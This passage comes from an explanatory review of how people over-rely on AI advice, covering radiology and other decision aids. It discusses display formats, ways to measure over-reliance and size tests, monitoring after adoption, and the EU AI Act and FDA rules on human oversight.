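The written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but had no clear effect on overrides of wrong advice (40.0% without, 37.7% with). Mishra and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of better judgement, because the effect on acceptance did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice. The group with both explanations and separate verdicts was right 66.9% of the time, so even these people would have done better by accepting every verdict. Mishra and colleagues cite an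 analysis of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern, in which people with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

### Making people think before they accept

Some designers try to slow people down instead of giving them more information. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. The user may have to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or respond to a question about it. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). Cao and colleagues report that cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues report that it did so but required more effort.

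Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six additions to an AI's suggestions in a task about planning meals for people with diabetes. The additions were a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a request for the user's own confidence, questions generated by the AI, and a chart of past performance. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the additions.

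The first two steps show that answering before they saw the AI's advice did not protect people from its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own (46%). This was close to the rate at which they corrected their wrong answers when the AI was right (200 of 481, or 42%). Accuracy rose only from about 65% to 68%.

Of the additions, confidence levels have the clearest support, with a significant gain in accuracy (p = 0.004). The AI's questions, which were meant to make people think, brought no significant gain, but with 18 people for each addition, that is weak evidence that they don't work. The paper also gives contradictory accounts of whether the text or the visual explanations helped. Chen and colleagues tested each addition against the same people's earlier answers, so the results don't show that one addition was better than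 another.

Other experiments show how a person's first answer affects their response to advice. In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, 27 students solved visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When it contradicted theirs, they adopted it 81.8% of the time if their initial confidence was 1 out of 5 and 35.9% if it was 5. Confident people are therefore less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also less likely to correct a mistake. An explanation shown afterwards made the students more confident but not more accurate.

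When advice agrees with a person's first answer, its effect is harder to see. Cao's participants changed their answer in only six of the 375 cases where the AI agreed with them, and when they kept it, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100. Agreement gives people little reason to recheck their answer, even when they and the AI are both wrong.

None of these three experiments compared advice after a first answer with advice from the start, so they do not show whether Kunar's benefit from delayed boxes extends to judgement tasks. It may not, because her delayed boxes helped mainly where a misplaced box would have distracted people from the rest of the image, and judging the price of a car involves no such distraction. Any benefit would have to come from people forming their own view first, and that view would have to be good enough to be worth keeping.

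### Hedges, confidence figures and highlighted passages

A language model can convey uncertainty through its wording, with a number or by highlighting parts of its answer. Evidence on how each affects people is still limited. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found three studies on how AI systems communicate certainty, with an average of 151 participants. One compared weak openings such as "I'm not sure, but…" with firm ones such as "The answer is…". Another review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, leaves open whether confidence works better as a range or as a rating from low to high.

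A verbal hedge works like an ordered category with two or three levels and has the same weaknesses. Readers cannot see where the cut-offs are, and "probably" may mean 60% to one person and 90% to another. To be useful, hedges also have to be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. If a model hedges everything, readers will learn to skip the hedges, much as radiologists learn to dismiss marks. If it rarely hedges, its firm tone will reassure readers and make its confident errors harder to catch.

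A numerical confidence estimate is less vague than a verbal one but can be just as uninformative, as the LSAT percentages were. Older findings about a particular model's overconfidence are not enough to judge a current model.

Highlighting passages is the format most like marking a mammogram, because it directs the reader's attention to places in a longer text. Suppose a model writes a report with 1,000 factual claims, of which 50 are wrong, and software highlights 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones. It will highlight 130 claims, of which 35 (27%) will be wrong. If a better model makes five errors in 1,000 claims, the same software will highlight about 103 claims, of which three or four will be wrong. Highlighting that was useful with the weaker model would then resemble older computer-aided detection (CAD), and readers would have good reason to ignore it.

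The radiology results also suggest that reviewers may miss errors in text that isn't highlighted. In the first case, 15 wrong claims carry no highlight, and a reader may skim them because she takes the missing highlight as a sign that they are correct. This is only a hypothesis, since someone reading for meaning has to go through the unmarked sentences anyway, which a person searching an image does not. Linking each highlight to the relevant source matters more than the highlight itself, because the reader needs evidence to settle whether the claim is wrong.

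An AI-suggested grade is already on the scale that teachers and examiners have to use, so they can leave it unchanged, as the radiologists in Dratsch's study could with a BI-RADS category. If copying explains some of those radiologists' errors, teachers and examiners are also at risk of copying wrong grades. They might grade more accurately if they saw the AI's comments on specific passages first and its suggested grade only after entering their own.

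### What has carried over

The best-replicated finding is that people dismiss correct alarms when most alarms are false. Professional screeners did so in two simulations, with time limits and prevalence closer to real work than in most laboratory tasks. People have also struggled to tell right advice from wrong well beyond radiology, when judging skin photographs, meals and car prices. In the car experiment, more detail made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

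Graded scores have not shown a general benefit. Confidence figures did not reliably reduce the acceptance of wrong advice in Cao's or Ha's experiments, and they did not improve accuracy in the puzzles or the LSAT questions. Chen's meal planners are the exception. These results don't refute the coloured-ring experiments, because the tasks are so different, but a designer outside medicine should not assume that a percentage will help. The loss of attention to unmarked targets also did not occur with guns and knives, though the screeners knew that the aid could not detect these weapons.

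On-demand displays like those Samulski tested, where reviewers click on a detail that worries them, remain largely untested in jobs outside medicine. The same seems true of highlighted errors in long texts, and of the format of flags and scores for moderators, judges and examiners. The radiology findings are a source of hypotheses for these jobs, and the most useful ones are probably about judgement more than search.

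## Testing whether a format causes over-reliance

An organisation that finds no evidence from a job like its own can test the formats itself. It first has to decide what counts as over-reliance, which researchers disagree about. It then gives its reviewers the same advice in each format and compares how they use it.

### Wrong advice or a bad bet

Most experiments judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. A reviewer over-relies if she accepts wrong advice and under-relies if she rejects right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses these definitions.

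*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues for a strategy-graded definition instead. Under that definition, a reviewer relies on advice appropriately if she accepts it when she could expect, before knowing the outcome, that the aid would do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

Fok and Weld have two objections to judging reliance by its outcome. First, nobody can tell whether the reliance was appropriate until the result is known, yet a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and is unlucky did not choose badly. Second, the judgment can differ between cases that looked the same when the decision was made. In their example, two loan applications have identical details and a program gives the same advice on both, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. A loan officer who followed the advice both times would count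 as relying on it appropriately once and inappropriately once.

In the most persuasive example, a person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI on the rare occasion when it is wrong, grading her decision by its outcome counts it as over-reliance, even though it would have been foolish to ignore the advice.

This is convincing about single decisions, but the strategy-graded definition is also difficult to apply, because the better choice depends on what the reviewer could have known. Fok and Weld list several possibilities. She might know only how accurate she and the aid have been in the past. She should then always follow the more accurate of the two, and can never outperform it. She might also recognise the kind of case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in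 snow. Or she might know that the aid rarely raises a false alarm, and so accept its positive results and check only the negative ones. Suppose a radiologist copies a category from a program that is more accurate overall than she is. She relies well by the first standard, but may rely badly by the second if she usually judges that kind of patch better than the program does.

Experiments still report outcomes mainly because they are easy to measure. The researcher needs only the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. Grading the reviewer's strategy also requires an estimate of how likely the reviewer was to be right without the advice. The method in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) requires the same estimate, since it classes advice as better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone.

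Researchers can roughly estimate when it is reasonable to follow the aid by measuring how accurate reviewers are without it. Suppose unaided reviewers judge 80% of faint densities correctly, while the aid is right about 60% of them. Following the aid against one's own judgement on a faint density is then usually a poor choice. If the percentages were reversed, it would usually be a good choice, even in the cases where the aid was wrong. Researchers can report cases where unaided reviewers are more accurate separately from cases where the aid is more accurate, because only the former give clear evidence of over-reliance.

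Grading decisions by their outcomes is less misleading when comparing formats than when judging one reviewer. If reviewers see the same cases and the same advice in both formats, bad luck affects both formats equally. The researcher can then attribute a difference in acceptance of the advice to the format, but still has to find out whether the difference is an improvement.

### Three rates to measure

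A test should report at least these rates:

acceptance of right advice = right advice that reviewers followed / all right advice

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong advice that reviewers followed / all wrong advice

harmful switches = correct first answers that reviewers gave up for wrong advice / all correct first answers that wrong advice contradicted

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct first answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) instead reports how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong, called relative self-reliance (RSR). Its counterpart, relative AI reliance (RAIR), is how often people correct a wrong first answer when the advice is right. Chen's meal planners had an RSR of 54% and a RAIR of 42%, so they resisted wrong advice about as often as they failed to benefit from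 right advice (58%).

When reviewers accept wrong advice, some would have made the same mistake alone. Counting only harmful switches, where a reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, excludes these cases and so gives better evidence that the aid caused the error. But this requires an answer given before the advice, which reviewers don't give if they see the advice from the start. Asking them for one would change the procedure being tested. Researchers can instead compare their errors with those of unaided reviewers on the same cases.

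Two common measures of reliance cannot show over-reliance. The switch fraction is how often people adopt the aid's answer after first disagreeing with it, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards that answer on a continuous scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that both measure how much people rely on an aid, not whether they should.

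### Less over-reliance can mean worse decisions

Suppose reviewers make yes-or-no decisions with the same aid in two formats. Format A might be a bold recommendation and format B a more tentative one:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right advice | 95% | 85% |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 60% | 35% |
| Correct decisions if the aid is right 80% of the time | 84% | 81% |
| Correct decisions if the aid is right 60% of the time | 73% | 77% |

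With two options, a reviewer decides correctly when she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, the calculation is

A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84

B: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.81

Format B greatly reduces over-reliance, but reviewers decide better with format A, because they reject less of the right advice and most of the advice is right. With the weaker aid, B is the better format. If a is the share of advice that is right, the formats tie when

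0.10 × a = 0.25 × (1 − a), so a ≈ 0.71

An organisation that compared only the acceptance of wrong advice would choose B every time.

Reviewers tell right advice from wrong about equally well with either format. If accepting right advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.39 with A and 1.42 with B. The criterion is −0.95 with A and −0.33 with B, so B mainly makes reviewers less willing to accept advice. A format that helped them tell right advice from wrong would reduce their acceptance of wrong advice without also lowering their acceptance of right advice by ten points, as B does.

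The comparison also depends on how often reviewers make errors without advice. Suppose reviewers working alone are right 70% of the time, whether or not the aid is right. On 100 cases with wrong advice, they would give the aid's wrong answer 30 times anyway. If seeing that answer from the aid never leads them to correct it, format A adds 30 harmful switches out of a possible 70 (43%), and format B adds five (7%). The gap between the formats is therefore much wider than the gap between 60% and 35%. With either aid, reviewers still do better in both formats than they do alone.

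These accuracy figures weight all errors equally. With the better aid, B produces less total harm than A if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.6 times as bad as rejecting right advice. In cancer screening, the harm also depends on whether the wrong advice was a false alarm or a missed cancer, so each type of wrong advice needs its own acceptance rate.

With more than two options, a reviewer can reject wrong advice and still answer wrongly. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both always know when the AI is right, and otherwise answer for themselves. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% and 55%, although both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. Fok and Weld conclude that overall performance is the better objective. That seems right for choosing a format, but a department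 also needs the separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice to predict what will happen when the aid changes.

### Running the comparison

The test starts with a baseline in which reviewers judge the same cases without the aid. A researcher needs this baseline to separate errors the aid caused from errors reviewers would have made anyway, such as many of the missed bombs in Huegli's study. The baseline should come from separate sessions, because reviewers may search less carefully when they know advice will follow.

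Every format then has to present identical advice, from the same program, on the same cases and with the same errors. The advice should also appear at the same moment, unless the test is about timing. Hupse's comparison of prompts with an on-demand display did not meet this condition, because only the on-demand marks came with scores. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, adds that the role of the software may affect the comparison. Results for software that radiologists use as a second reader may not hold if they see its output while they read.

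A graded score makes it harder to keep the advice identical across formats, because a score is not right or wrong in itself. The researcher can apply the flag's threshold to both formats. With the example aid, a healthy case that scores 1.3 counts as wrong advice whether the reviewer sees a box or a number, and she follows that advice if she reports a target. If she sees from the number that the evidence is weak and rejects the advice, she has benefited from the format, and the test should detect that benefit.

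A good aid seldom makes mistakes, so the researcher has to add cases that it gets wrong, including both false flags and missed targets. A test with only false flags would favour a format that makes reviewers more sceptical of boxes, even if it also made them search unmarked images less. Real errors from an archive are better than invented ones because they are more likely to have representative scores. About three quarters of the example aid's false flags score below 2. A graded display would look more dangerous than it is if every false flag in the test scored 3, and safer than it is if every one scored 1.3.

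Too many seeded errors also distort the result. In Dratsch's experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers who notice so many errors may become suspicious, so the test could understate how often they would accept wrong advice after months with a reliable aid. The test would also exaggerate the total harm. With format A, reviewers would follow 18 wrong suggestions per 100 cases if 30% of the advice were wrong, but only 3 if 5% were wrong.

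The prevalence of targets in the test should be as close as possible to that in ordinary work. An enriched case set, one with far more targets than usual, makes reviewers readier to report a target, as it probably did with Al-Bazzaz's radiologists. It also changes how sensible it is to follow the aid, since reporting everything the example aid flags is a good strategy at 50% prevalence but a very bad one at 1%. A statistician can reweight the results to the true prevalence, but can't correct for how differently reviewers might have behaved if targets had been rare.

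Each reviewer should use the formats in random order, because if everyone uses the old format first, practice and remembered cases will make the new one look better. The break between sessions should be long enough for reviewers to forget the cases. Researchers call this break a washout, and Hong and Al-Bazzaz both allowed at least a month. A washout does not erase what reviewers have learned about the aid, so a reviewer who saw it make an obvious error in the first session may distrust it in the second, whatever the format. Random order spreads this effect over both formats, and comparing only the first sessions shows whether it was large.

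Finally, the researcher should analyse the results by reviewer and by case. An average can hide the fact that a format helps specialists but misleads beginners. The average can also depend on one or two errors that were unusually easy to see, as may have happened in the LSAT experiment. The statistical model should treat both the reviewers and the cases as samples from larger groups. Otherwise the analysis will treat 20 people's judgments of the same four errors as 80 independent observations.

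Asking reviewers which format they prefer cannot replace these steps, because most radiologists in Melbourne preferred a display that did not improve their results.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose reviewers really do accept 60% of wrong advice in format A and 35% in format B. A test with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong-advice judgements it needs in each format is

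n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65)]² / (0.60 − 0.35)² ≈ 62

Here 0.475 is the average of the two acceptance rates. If 5% of the advice is wrong, reviewers must judge about 62 / 0.05 = 1,240 cases in each format to see 62 errors.

Smaller differences need far larger tests. By the same formula, distinguishing 60% from 50% takes 388 judgements of wrong advice per format, or 7,760 cases. Cao's comparison of confidence formats had only 18 to 24 such judgements per format, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

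The 62 judgements also have to be independent, and judgements by one person usually are not, because some people follow advice more readily than others. If separate groups use the two formats, the researcher multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of wrong-advice judgements per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer. With ten judgements each and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the requirement rises from 62 to 118. Twelve reviewers would each have to judge 200 cases. Having the same people use both formats reduces the problem, because a trusting reviewer is trusting in both, but it remains if the change of format affects some people much more than others. Judgements of the same case are correlated too, so adding reviewers cannot make up for having only a handful of errors.

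A test needs about 62 errors of each kind to measure false flags and missed targets separately. With the example aid at 1% prevalence, about 620 cases would include 62 false flags. But the aid misses only about 11 targets in every 10,000 cases, so 62 missed targets would take about 56,000 cases. A fully realistic test of omission errors is therefore impractical for nearly everyone. One compromise is to add missed targets from an archive but keep them rare. Ten reviewers could each read 600 cases that include six or seven missed targets, or about 1%. That is about nine times the natural rate, but an unmarked image would still almost always be normal.

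A test large enough to measure over-reliance may be too small to show whether decisions improved. With the aid that is right 80% of the time, detecting the difference between 84% and 81% correct decisions would take about 2,500 independent judgements per format, twice as many as the test of wrong advice needs. A department that stops at 1,240 could easily find that format B reduces over-reliance but miss that it makes decisions worse. It can reduce this risk by putting its measured acceptance rates into the accuracy calculation and reporting the uncertainty of the result.

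### Monitoring a format after adoption

A format that passes the test may work differently a year later. Brady and colleagues recommend checking an AI program's accuracy both before and after introducing it. They also warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed. An experiment may not reproduce those conditions.

The override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers go against the aid, is the easiest number to collect. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, but the rate is easy to misread. With format A and an aid that is right 80% of the time, reviewers override it in 12% of cases. If an update makes the aid right 95% of the time and reviewers behave as before, the rate falls to about 7%. It would also fall if reviewers had become complacent. A department can tell these two causes apart only if it knows how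 often the advice was right, so it should record overrides separately for each displayed level and check a sample of them.

The sample has to include accepted advice, because a reviewer who over-relies on the aid accepts its wrong advice instead of overriding it. A second reviewer should judge these cases without seeing the aid's output or the first decision, or she may make the same mistake for the same reason. Audits work well for false flags but poorly for missed targets, because few unflagged cases contain a target. At 1% prevalence, a random 1,000 cases that the example aid leaves unflagged would contain about one. Sampling only cases that scored between 0.5 and the threshold of 1.28 would raise this to about four per 1,000. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds give better information about missed targets, but only after a long delay.

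Inserting known cases into the ordinary workload is faster, and airports already do something similar with projected images of weapons. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes drills to check for over-reliance. A hospital could insert archived examinations with known outcomes, including some on which the aid was wrong, while keeping the inserted results out of patients' records. Staff would need to know that some cases are inserted, but not which ones.

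Inserted cases also show whether a reviewer's criterion is drifting. Suppose she reports 80% of the inserted targets and 10% of the non-targets in one year, and 70% and 6% in the next. Her ability to tell targets from non-targets has barely changed, since d′ is about 2.1 in both years. Her criterion has risen from 0.22 to 0.52, which means she now needs more evidence before she reports a target. Feedback on her missed cases might correct this, but practice at recognising cancers would not. A stricter threshold in a software update could also have caused the shift, so the department should check whether the dates match before it attributes the shift to the reviewer or the format.

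### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be aware of automation bias and able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. These duties are to be "appropriate and proportionate". The article does not prescribe a display format or limit how often reviewers may accept wrong advice.

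Awareness is a weak standard for oversight, because people who know that an aid can be wrong still follow its errors, as participants in Skitka's and Kunar's studies did. A provider that wanted evidence of effective oversight would have to measure what reviewers do. Article 14 sets out a specific checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions to this procedure for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

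Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The second date applies to most radiology software, because the other safety laws include the rules on medical devices.

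Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hospital could therefore keep using an older display that would not meet the new requirements. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

In the United States, the format of advice can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains four legal criteria that exempt some software for health professionals from device regulation. Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so computer-aided detection for mammograms remains a device whether it shows a flag, a score or a category.

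Software that works from other medical information meets the third criterion if it gives a list of diagnostic or treatment options, even in order of priority, as long as it is not intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement. It does not meet the criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

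In the FDA's examples, this exception covers a program that turns a radiologist's own findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, but not one that also analyses the image. It also covers a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but not one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA's earlier guidance, from 2022, had drawn complaints that it imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

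The FDA discusses automation bias under its fourth criterion, which requires software to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's definition covers both of Skitka's errors, omission and commission, but it counts following advice as an error only when the advice is incorrect. The FDA considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, so software for time-critical decisions fails the criterion. It says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion.

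None of the experiments described here tested whether a list leads to less over-reliance than a single recommendation. A hurried doctor could accept the first item on a ranked list as readily as a lone suggestion, or the alternatives could remind her of a diagnosis she had not considered. A researcher could test this by showing the same top recommendation alone to one group and at the head of a list to another, then counting how often each group chose it when it was wrong.
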